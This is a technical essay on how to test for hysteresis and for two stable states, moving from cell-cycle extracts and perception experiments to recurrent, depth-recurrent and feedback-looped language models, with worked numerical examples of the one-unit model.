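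Extracts in interphase entered mitosis with 40 nanomolar cyclin but not with 32. Extracts already in mitosis stayed there with 24 nanomolar but not with 16. At 24 and 32 nanomolar, an extract remained in whichever state it had started in. Each extract received a fixed dose, so a lag behind a changing input cannot explain the difference.

The difference in thresholds might have come from a difference in composition, because the second set of extracts had an extra hour to make proteins, including one that helps to activate Cdc2. Sha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, stopping protein production at the same time in both sets and using a degradable cyclin to push one set into mitosis. The threshold for staying in mitosis was still two to three times lower than the threshold for entering it, but they don't show the data for this result.

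The measured threshold also depended on how long Sha and colleagues waited. After they added cyclin, extracts took 60 minutes to enter mitosis at 40 nanomolar, 45 minutes at 50, and 30 minutes at 60 or more. Someone who checked after 40 minutes would have placed the threshold between 50 and 60 nanomolar. Sha and colleagues treat this slowing near the threshold as another signature of hysteresis. It supports their model, which had predicted it, but it is weaker evidence of hysteresis than the two thresholds, because a system with feedback too weak to create a second stable state also slows down near its midpoint.

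The upward and downward jumps need not be the same size. Cdc2 activity in the mitotic extracts declined in proportion to cyclin, so the remaining drop was small when the extracts switched off. An experimenter who looked for a drop as large as the original rise could miss the lower switching point.

In the same year, Joseph Pomerening and colleagues in James Ferrell's laboratory found a similar loop. According to Stanford University's *Bistable Switches and Cell Cycle Oscillations*, Cdc2 activity rose sharply at about 70 nanomolar cyclin when they increased the dose, and fell sharply at about 40 when they reduced it. The absolute values differ from those of Sha and colleagues, who found that some batches of cyclin were more potent than others. The ratio between the thresholds is more comparable, at about 1.75 in Pomerening's experiment and somewhere between 1.3 and 2.5 in Sha's.

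Hysteresis in a response does not show which part of the system is bistable. In *Bistable, Biphasic Regulation of PP2A-B55 Accounts for the Dynamics of Mitotic Substrate Phosphorylation*, Kamenz, Gelens and Ferrell (2020) trace the abrupt phosphorylation of proteins at mitosis to bistable regulation of PP2A-B55, an enzyme that removes the phosphates. Biologists had attributed it to bistability in the activation of Cdc2. A brain area could likewise show hysteresis because it receives signals from a bistable area elsewhere, even if it is not bistable itself.

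### Letters that appear and fade

Kleinschmidt and colleagues looked for hysteresis in human vision by recording activity across the brain while participants identified letters as the contrast changed (*The neural structures expressing perceptual hysteresis in visual letter recognition*, 2002). Avidan and Behrmann describe two patterns in the results (*Correlations between the fMRI BOLD signal and visual perception*, 2002). Some activity was brief and accompanied a change in what people saw, while other activity showed hysteresis and lasted as long as people kept seeing the letter.

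The long-lasting pattern would be expected if the brain keeps a letter in an ignited state after the contrast has fallen below the level needed to ignite it. But the scanner measures blood flow, which follows neural activity by several seconds. If contrast rose and fell by 1 percentage point per second and the signal lagged by 5 seconds, the signal would change 5 points late in each direction and show a gap of 10 points even if the neurons had none. Researchers have to correct for this delay before they can attribute a gap to the neurons.

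A person who has just seen a letter also knows what to look for as it fades. Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues (2011), in *Expectations change the signatures and timing of electrophysiological correlates of perceptual awareness*, varied expectation and the strength of the evidence independently. They recorded the brain's electrical response to stimuli that emerged from noise and then returned to it. *Cortical Neural Synchronization Underlies Primary Visual Consciousness of Qualia* recounts that, with little expectation, responses to seen and unseen letters differed at around the time of the P3. With strong expectation, they already differed at the time of the P2, an earlier wave.

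Expectation thus changed the processing of the stimulus, not just the final answer. It can also create a gap without a second state. In the one-unit model with *w* = 3.8, suppose knowing the letter adds 0.3 to the input. The response then passes its midpoint at −1.9 on the way up, when the person does not know the letter, and at −2.2 on the way down, when they do. This 0.3 gap remains however slowly the contrast changes, so varying the sweep speed cannot rule out expectation.

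### Expectation, memory and habit

Telling people the letter before every sweep gives them the same knowledge in both directions. The experimenter should also vary where each sweep starts and reverses, so that people cannot anticipate when the letter will appear or vanish. If the gap between the upward and downward thresholds disappears, the difference in knowledge probably caused it. If the gap remains, something else must be carrying over, such as a maintained percept or a reluctance to change one's answer.

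Memory of what one has just seen is harder to remove, but an interruption could distinguish its effect from a sustained percept. The experimenter lowers the contrast to a level at which people still see the letter but would not have seen it on the way up. The screen then goes blank long enough for the activity to die away, and the letter returns at the same contrast. People still remember the letter, so they should see it again if memory caused the difference between the sweeps. If they no longer see it, the earlier percept depended on uninterrupted activity. The upward sweep needs a similar blank, because the sudden return of a picture is itself a strong stimulus.

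People may also repeat their last answer until the evidence against it is overwhelming. To remove artefacts of this kind, Hock and Schöner changed the traditional procedure of raising or lowering a stimulus through its threshold in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*. A simple precaution is to end each sweep at an unpredictable point and ask for only one answer, so people have no earlier answer from that sweep to repeat.

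Martin, Kösem and van Wassenhove (2015), in *Hysteresis in Audiovisual Synchrony Perception*, asked people to judge only the last pair in each sequence of paired sights and sounds. They found hysteresis when people did not know in advance which pair would be last. People had given no earlier answer in the sequence, so repeating one cannot explain the effect. But the effect was the same whether the delay between sight and sound in the earlier pairs was constant or changed gradually, so it may reflect a general pull towards recent experience more than a switch set by the gradual change.

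*Spatially dynamic binaural cues have a larger influence on auditory stream segregation*, a study of how listeners separate sounds, offers a different defence. It argues that a uniform delay in responding would affect the whole range of stimuli equally, whereas the measured hysteresis was strongest where the stimulus was most ambiguous. This is a good argument against a fixed delay, but it does not rule out habit, because people are most likely to repeat their previous answer when they are unsure.

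Past input can also push perception away from what was just seen. After staring at a moving pattern, people tend to see a stationary pattern drift in the opposite direction, because the neurons that responded to the motion have adapted. In a sweep, adaptation can make people switch early, producing negative hysteresis. *Untangling perceptual memory* reports that adaptation operates at the same time as an influence that keeps the percept stable. Adaptation was confined to early visual areas, while the stabilizing influence involved a network of higher visual, frontal and parietal areas.

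A sweep measures only the balance between feedback and adaptation, so a small gap does not rule out a switch. If adaptation had the same effect as lowering the input by 0.4 after the one-unit model with *w* = 6 had been on for a while, the model would switch off at about −3.0 instead of −3.4. This would shrink the gap from 0.83 to 0.43, even though the feedback had not changed.

Presenting the same stimuli in random order provides a baseline. *Positive and negative hysteresis effects for the perception of geometric and emotional ambiguities* (2018) used pictures of the Mona Lisa whose mouth ranged from sad to happy. The experimenters showed them in rising, falling and random order, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers for each order. The order shifted the midpoint of the curve (p < 0.001) but had no significant effect on its steepness. Measuring only the steepness would therefore have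 missed the effect of the order.

Locating the effect in the brain only partly settles whether it arises in perception or in the decision. *Positive hysteresis in emotion recognition*, a study of changing facial expressions, found that face-processing regions and the right anterior insula were involved in the persistence of the percept. It describes the insula as a hub that supplies sensory information to regions involved in decisions. Persistence in such a network could mean that a face continues to look happy, that people are slow to change their judgment, or both.

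### Inputs that only seem equal

Kanai simulates an example of hysteresis in a workspace. In the simulation, a group of units can relay signals between specialised parts of a network, and a bistable context variable opens or closes the route through them. The state variable is a workspace index rather than the units' level of activity. The index combines how strongly the units pass signals on, how many independent signals they can carry, and how widely they connect the other parts of the network.

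The route opened when the drive to the context variable rose to +0.305 and closed when the drive fell to −0.305. With no drive, the index was 0.0019 if the route had been closed and 1.249 if it had been open, a difference of more than 600-fold. The simulation shows that hysteresis can affect whether a route is available even when the anatomy stays the same, which an experimenter who recorded only the units' average activity might overlook. It does not show that real workspaces are bistable, because Kanai built the bistability into the model.

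Kanai also analysed brain recordings from macaques that were awake, deeply anaesthetised or recovering. During recovery, some measures returned close to their waking values, while others remained lower. Kanai warns against reading this as a hysteresis loop, in which the brain needs less anaesthetic to stay unconscious than to become unconscious, because the anaesthetic concentrations were not matched. A difference between two brain states is evidence of hysteresis only if the input was the same in both.

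Kanai's warning applies to any sweep in which the nominal input differs from what reaches the system. A drug dose differs from the concentration in the brain, and the contrast of a letter on a screen doesn't include what the viewer has learned about the letter. In a language model, the preceding text is part of the input. Sha and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by checking that extra proteins did not cause the lower threshold.

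### Sweeping within one conversation

Separate prompts cannot produce a hysteresis loop in a language model, so the experimenter has to raise and lower the input within one conversation. The experimenter could show the model pictures of a dog, with contrast rising from 0 to 1 and falling again, and ask after each one whether there is a dog. The model might first say yes at 0.6 and keep saying yes until the contrast falls to 0.4. But when the contrast returns to 0.5, the context contains clearer pictures and several answers that mention a dog.

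A model with no second state could produce this gap by combining the present picture with earlier ones. Suppose it outputs "yes" when a weighted average of contrasts exceeds 0.5, with 70% of the weight on the present picture and the rest split equally among the three before it. If contrast changes in steps of 0.1, those three pictures are on average 0.2 weaker than the present one on the way up and 0.2 stronger on the way down. The model then switches at 0.56 on the way up and 0.44 on the way down, a gap of 0.12. Steps of 0.01 reduce the gap to 0.012, so a slower sweep can show that the gap is a lag caused by this kind of memory.

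If the remaining 30% is shared among all the earlier pictures, a slower sweep does not remove the gap between switching on and switching off. When the contrast first reaches a given value, the earlier pictures average half that value, however small the steps, so the model switches on at about 0.59. After the contrast has risen to 1, the average is higher, and the model stays on until the contrast falls to about 0.47, a gap of about 0.12. A transformer can attend to the whole conversation, so a loop that persists in slow sweeps is not enough to show that it is bistable.

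The experimenter can control for this by matching the contexts. In one conversation, the model sees pictures with contrasts of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and finally 0.5. In the other, the two groups of five come in the opposite order. Both conversations contain the same ten pictures before the test, but the first approaches 0.5 from below and the second from above. A model that averages all earlier pictures equally will give the same answer in both. A model that gives extra weight to the most recent pictures may give different answers, but holding the contrast at 0.5 for several pictures should make them converge.

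The model's own answers need a separate control, because language models learn to continue a text consistently. After five "yes" answers, another "yes" is likely whatever the picture shows. The experimenter can replace every answer with the same neutral word, or ask no question until the last picture. The experimenter can also insert false answers, by replacing those in the conversation where the contrast fell to 0.5 with the "no" answers from the one where it rose. If the final answer matches the inserted answers, the loop came from the text of the replies.

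A gap that remains after both controls could still arise because the model attends to the most recent pictures or to copies of their content. The experimenter can block this attention, as in the test for self-sustaining activity, and once all of it is blocked, the gap must disappear. A sweep within a conversation can therefore show which stored material the model uses and whether its order matters, but not whether a state sustains itself between one picture and the next.

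### Sweeping a recurrent state

In a recurrent network, the experimenter can change the input while the state carries over, and the network cannot reread earlier text. The bistable unit of De Geeter and colleagues is a good test of the procedure because its switching points are known. With β = 1.5, a slow sweep should switch it on at an input of 0.905 and off at −0.905. With β = −1.5, the gap between the switching points should disappear. A state-space model that receives all its tokens from the experimenter should also show no gap, although its memory may fade so slowly that the sweep has to be very long.

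The designers of the language-model agents with an explicit emotional state, whose loop grew with their inertia, could also make the decline and recovery more gradual and see whether the area between them shrinks. An area that tends to zero would point to slow recovery, while an area that levels off above zero would suggest that the agents had two stable emotional states under the same conditions.

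For a depth-recurrent language model, the input to sweep is the embedded prompt. The experimenter could blend the embeddings of two prompts of equal length, one about the sea and one about a desert, and change the proportions by 0.05 every few iterations without resetting the state. The precautions for swapping prompts also apply here, so that no earlier blend remains readable.

The number of iterations at each step sets how fast the input changes. If the slowest disturbance shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per iteration, 44% of it remains after 16 iterations but only 4% after 64. A gap that appears with 16 iterations per step and nearly vanishes with 64 is probably a lag. If the gap stays the same with 64, 256 and 1,024, the model probably has two stable states at some inputs between the switching points. As a check, the experimenter can reset the state to the same starting point before each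 step. The gap should then disappear. If it does not, some trace of earlier inputs must have survived the reset.

The absence of a loop is harder to interpret. The blend from sea to desert is only one path through a space of thousands of dimensions, and the model could be bistable for inputs off that path. It could also have a second state that a gradual sweep along the path never reaches. Finding such a state requires holding the input fixed and starting the model from many different states.

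## Testing for two stable states under one input

In a starting-state test, the experimenter sets the network's internal state to some value, runs the network under a fixed input until it settles, and repeats this from other starting values. If the runs settle into different states, the network has more than one stable state under that input.

### Two starts, one unit

In steps of τ, the activity of the one-unit model follows the map

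*x*(*n* + 1) = σ(*wx*(*n*) + *I*)

The table shows runs starting at 0.4 and 0.6 for two versions of the unit. The unit has two stable states when *w* = 6 and *I* = −3, but only one, at 0.5, when *w* = 3.8 and *I* = −1.9.

| Step | *w* = 6, from 0.4 | *w* = 6, from 0.6 | *w* = 3.8, from 0.4 | *w* = 3.8, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.646 | 0.406 | 0.594 |
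| 5 | 0.116 | 0.884 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

With strong feedback, the gap between the runs grows from 0.2 to 0.86 and stays there. With weak feedback, the gap closes so slowly that after ten steps each run is still 56% as far from 0.5 as it was at the start. Someone who stopped there could wrongly report two stable states. Starting the runs further apart makes this mistake easier, because runs that start at 0 and 1 are still at 0.37 and 0.63 after ten steps.

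A state can still be some distance from its fixed point when each step changes it only slightly. Close to a stable fixed point, the remaining distance is multiplied by a constant factor λ, less than 1, at each step. If the last step moved the state by *d*, the state still has *d*λ/(1 − λ) to go. For the unit with weak feedback, λ is 0.95, so a state that has just moved by 0.001 is still 0.019 from its fixed point. The experimenter can estimate λ from the ratio of two successive changes and use it to work out whether two unfinished runs are heading for the same fixed point.

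Some networks never stop changing. With *w* = −6 and *I* = 3, high activity at one step produces low activity at the next. Runs from 0.4 and 0.6 are at 0.07 and 0.93 after ten steps, and have swapped values after eleven. Both runs follow the same repeating cycle of states, or orbit, one step apart. Comparing them at a single step would wrongly suggest two stable states, so the experimenter has to compare all the states that each run visits.

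### Fixed points, boundaries and pushes

Running a network forwards leads only to its stable states. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a way to find the unstable ones too, by searching for states that the network changes least. The search minimises

*q*(*x*) = ½|*F*(*x*) − *x*|²

where *F*(*x*) is the state that follows *x*. This quantity is zero at every fixed point, stable or not. For the unit with *w* = 6 and *I* = −3, searches from different starts end at 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929. In a large network, states from ordinary runs make good starting points.

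A search can also get stuck where *q* is small but not zero. Raising the input to −2.5 takes the unit just past the fold at −2.585, where the off state disappears. *q* still has a local minimum at an activity of 0.197, with a value of only 0.0001. Activity that starts at 0 moves slowly through this region and takes 16 steps to pass 0.5. After ten steps, runs from 0 and 1 are at 0.25 and 0.96, although only the on state exists. Farid calls the trace left by a vanished pair of fixed points a "ghost". To rule out a ghost, the experimenter has to continue the search until *q* reaches the level of rounding error.

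The next step is to check whether each fixed point is stable. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each part of the next state with respect to each part of the present one. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the map multiplies small disturbances in particular directions. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude less than 1. For the single unit, the only eigenvalue is the loop gain, which exceeds 1 only at the middle fixed point. In a larger network, a fixed point with exactly one eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1 is a good candidate for a point on the boundary between two stable states, because nearby states leave it in two opposite directions.

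Bisection locates the boundary without any derivatives. With *w* = 6 and *I* = −2.8, the stable states are at 0.10 and 0.95. A run from halfway between them, at 0.52, ends in the on state, so the boundary is lower. A run from 0.31 ends in the off state, and one from 0.42 ends in the on state. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 0.001, at about 0.397. Each halving adds about two steps to the run, because near the boundary a state's distance from it grows by a factor of only 1.44 per step.

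Finally, the experimenter pushes the network across the boundary. With the input still at −2.8 and the unit resting at 0.10, the unit returns to 0.10 after a push of 0.25. A push of 0.35 raises it to 0.45, and it then climbs to 0.95 and stays there. A downward push of 0.6 returns it to the off state. An excitable system might also respond to a large enough push with a burst, but it would then return to its original state.

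In a network with many units, the boundary is a surface, and bisection along one line finds one point on it. A run that starts very close to that point often passes near an unstable fixed point before moving away, so a state from the run can be used as a starting point for minimising *q*.

### Where Huginn settles

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the depth-recurrent model that scored below the transformer average on the Ignition Index. Huginn's repeated block receives the embedded prompt at every iteration, but the state begins as random numbers, 5,280 at each token position, so every run already has a new starting state.

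In recordings from a small number of example prompts, the state converged to a fixed point at many positions. At the "3" in a question about someone who makes a 3 egg omelette, it entered an orbit. At the word "wrong" in another prompt, it drifted in one direction, which the model might use to count iterations. The drift cannot continue forever, because the block rescales its output to a standard length.

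When Geiping and colleagues restarted the model from several random states, they saw the same fixed points, orbits and drifts, which they call path independence. This is evidence against bistability for the prompts they tested. They designed the model to behave this way, using random starts and supplying the input again at every step to encourage convergence to a result that does not depend on the start. Training probably discourages bistability too, because the model has to predict the next token well from any random start.

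The strength of a negative result depends on the number of starts. If a second state attracted 45% of random starts, five starts would all miss it about one time in twenty. If it attracted only 1%, it would take about 300 starts to make a miss that unlikely. Random numbers may also be poor starting states, since a second state might attract only states that already represent something. States that the model reached under other prompts would be a better test.

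The one-unit model has two stable states only in a narrow band of inputs, and a prompt that asks a clear question may lie far outside any such band. A prompt halfway between two readings, or a blend of two prompts, would be more likely to reveal a second state. So we can't yet tell from Huginn's path independence on ordinary prompts how it behaves at a threshold.

Information in such a model moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian are those of each position's own 5,280 by 5,280 block. The experimenter can therefore check stability one position at a time instead of working with the whole Jacobian. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the state has 528,000 numbers and the Jacobian has about 280 billion entries. Applying a block repeatedly to a small random disturbance gives the size of its largest eigenvalue without writing the matrix out.

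*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a stable fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning, and as a guarantee of convergence. The guarantee holds only for states close enough to that point. Another stable fixed point could attract other states, so the model might finish with two different answers to the same question, depending on where it started.

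Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, tracked Huginn's scores for multiple-choice answers over 32 iterations. On 128 general-knowledge questions, 61 of the answers after 4 iterations differed from the final ones. That number fell to 20 after 16 iterations and 8 after 24. The changes in the answers' relative scores also shrank about 14-fold between the early and late iterations they compared. But the last iteration still changed 4 of the answers. Luo and Yu did not compare starting states, so their results show how quickly the model settles, but not whether it could settle elsewhere. They also studied Ouro, another depth-recurrent model, which normally runs for only 4 iterations. That would usually be too few for a starting-state test, as the unit with *w* = 3.8 shows.

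The state may not have settled even when the answer stops changing, because the answers' scores can move a long way without changing which one is highest. Scores that appear constant don't prove that the state is fixed either. On 74 of 992 updates in Huginn, the relative scores of the answers did not change at all, but these plateaus disappeared when Luo and Yu computed the scores with higher numerical precision.

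Rounding can even create a second state. Huginn normally runs in a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. Suppose a computer calculated each step of the unit with *w* = 3.8 accurately but stored the unit's activity in that format. The run from 0.4 would stop at 0.482 and the run from 0.6 at 0.535, because the next change would be too small to alter the stored value. Both runs would look stable, although the unit's only fixed point lies between them. Repeating the test at higher precision exposes the error.

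### Feeding a model its own predictions

An ordinary transformer becomes an iterated map if its output is fed back as its input. In normal generation, each output is a single token and the text keeps growing. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, instead fed back a continuous vector and kept the input length fixed. At each step, the model read the same short prompt followed by one input vector and produced a probability for every next token. The average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, became the next input vector.

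Jones varied the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even as it rises, and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed direction that Jones added to the activations in a middle layer. The main vector was the difference between the average activations for eight philosophical sentences and those for eight neutral ones. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, changing these settings moved the loop between repeating text and chaos, in which tiny differences grow and the sequence never repeats.

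The most relevant result comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. Jones proved that, at one combination of temperature and steering strength, the loop has two attracting orbits, one that repeats every two steps and one that repeats every three. Where the loop starts determines which orbit it enters. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the exact value, so rounding cannot have produced the second orbit. If a stable state can be an orbit as well as a fixed point, this is bistability in a loop through a real language model.

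It is hard to say how common such coexistence is, because the standard runs all began from the same vector. A map of those runs across temperatures and steering strengths therefore shows only one outcome for each setting. A test for bistability would run every setting from many starting vectors.

Chaos makes such tests harder to interpret. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the resulting rounding differences altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Two runs of a chaotic loop can therefore diverge even if they start from the same vector and belong to the same attractor. Chaos can also be temporary. In one region of the settings, only 74% of a sample of apparently chaotic loops were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

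The Jacobian of this loop shows where small differences grow. It combines the network's response with the spread of token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, divided by the temperature. If only two tokens compete and one has probability *p*, that spread is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the slope of the logistic function. Small differences therefore grow most easily when the tokens are nearly tied.

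Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, reduced a similar loop to exactly two tokens, A and B. Let *m* be the share of A in the mixture that returns to the model. If the model combined its scores for A and B in exact proportion to the mixture, the next share would be

*m*(*n* + 1) = σ(2*Lm*(*n*) + *b* − *L*)

Here *b* is the average of two log-odds for A over B, one after reading A and the other after reading B, and *L* is half the difference between them. This is the one-unit map with *w* = 2*L* and *I* = *b* − *L*. Without a shared preference (*b* = 0), two stable mixtures appear when *L* exceeds 2, or equivalently when *w* exceeds 4. Setting *L* = 3 and *b* = 0 gives the unit with *w* = 6 and *I* = −3.

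Backour then measured *L* and *b* in two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, over 50 steps on each of 1,000 prompts. *L* was mostly above 2, and *b* was much smaller. Dividing the scores by a temperature reduces *L* in proportion. Backour replayed the measured values of *L* from starts with 25% and 75% of A. The two runs separated when the reduced *L* was well above 2 and merged when it was well below 2.

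This is a fair starting-state test of the equation, because both starts received the same sequence of *L*. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the two tokens, the context, *L* and *b* changed at every step, so there was no fixed input under which a mixture could settle. Backour also imposed the proportional mixing by running the model on each pure token and blending the scores afterwards, whereas real models distort mixtures well before they produce a score.

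### A halfway state in a single forward pass

A single forward pass does not apply the same map repeatedly, but an experimenter can still test whether its later layers push an intermediate state to one side. The experimenter first records two reference activations at a middle layer, one for "Spain" and one for "Italy" in the same sentence. In a third run, the experimenter replaces the activation at that layer with the midpoint of the two. At each later layer, the experimenter measures where the third run's activation falls on the line from that layer's "Spain" activation (0) to its "Italy" activation (1). The position stays near 0.5 if the layers preserve proportions and moves towards 0 or 1 if they separate the contents.

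Starting the model from closely spaced points along the line between the two reference activations shows where the outcome changes and how strongly the layers amplify differences there. Testing only the halfway point is not enough, because the boundary between the two outcomes may lie elsewhere, such as 43% of the way along. The experimenter also has to control the length of the activation vector. If the two references are equally long and at right angles, the point halfway between them is only 71% as long, and the model might react to the shorter length.

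Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, avoided this problem by varying the input along a circle through two activations, which keeps its length constant. They sent points on the circle through several layers and measured how fast the output changed as the input moved around it. The output changed slowly near each natural activation and much faster between them, a pattern they call a "velocity barrier". Artificial activations with similar statistics generally had no barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance.

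The barrier is a steep response between two flatter regions. The comparison with artificial activations also shows that training has matched these regions to the activations real text produces. But Finlayson and colleagues varied a position on a circle and passed each position through a block of layers once, without repeatedly feeding the output back in. Their "attracting basins" therefore need not contain stable states.

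They also found a pair of such regions for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Pushing the activation at one token position into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This resembles a push across a boundary, but the model might keep refusing because later tokens can attend to its first words of refusal, or to the keys and values stored from the altered activation.

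In another experiment, Backour blended two words at the input, as in the mixed-embedding experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, and followed the blend through the network's layers. One prompt asked whether something was hot or cold, and the blend combined "lava" with "fridge". A score of 1 meant that the activation kept the proportions of the blend, and 0 meant that it switched completely at the halfway point. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.33 at the last. Copies with random weights ended at 0.73, so training produced most of the sharpening. The final score also fell with model size, from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.13 in the largest.

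In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the score fell to 0.39 a quarter of the way through the layers but was back at 0.54 by the middle, so some of the separation had evidently reversed. A short stack of one-unit layers can reverse it completely. Suppose ten layers with *w* = 6 and *I* = −3 are followed by ten with *w* = 2 and *I* = −1. Runs that start at 0.4 and 0.6 reach 0.07 and 0.93 after layer 10, and an experimenter who measured only there would see two clear outcomes. Each of the next ten layers at least halves each run's distance from 0.5, so by layer 20 the two runs are less than 0.001 apart.

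In an ordinary transformer, the halfway test can show separation over a stretch of layers but not bistability. A stable state has to persist when the same map acts on it again, and an ordinary forward pass does not apply the same map again. Someone could feed the output of layer 40 back into layer 20 and repeat those layers many times, but any stable states would then belong to the altered network.

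### Two states that differ in availability

For ignition, a system must have two stable states that also differ in whether the rest of the network can use the content. Bistability alone is not enough, since an ordinary computer memory cell is bistable too. A recurrent unit like those of De Geeter and colleagues could hold a 1 or a −1 indefinitely and pass every test for two stable states, even if no other part of the network used the value.

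Two stable mixtures in Backour's equation do not meet this requirement, because they differ in which content dominates, token A or token B. Jones's two orbits are different repeating sequences, and the proof that they coexist does not show that a content is available in only one of them. The two states in Kanai's simulation come closer, since they differ in whether a route through the network is open under the same drive, but Kanai built that difference into the simulation.

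Suppose a depth-recurrent model had two stable states under one faint prompt about the sea. The experimenter could save both states and follow each with several questions, such as which animals live there, what to pack for a visit and how to say "sea" in French. Adding a question would not change the input to the prompt's positions, because information does not flow from later positions to earlier ones. If the model answered all the questions from one saved state and none from the other, the states would differ in how widely the content is available. If the answers differed on only one question, the content might be held in a local store that serves one purpose.

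The answers should also depend on the stored content, so replacing the sea with a desert in the saved state should change all of them to match. The model should answer unrelated questions equally well from the states with and without the sea, because otherwise the state without it might be one in which the model no longer works properly.
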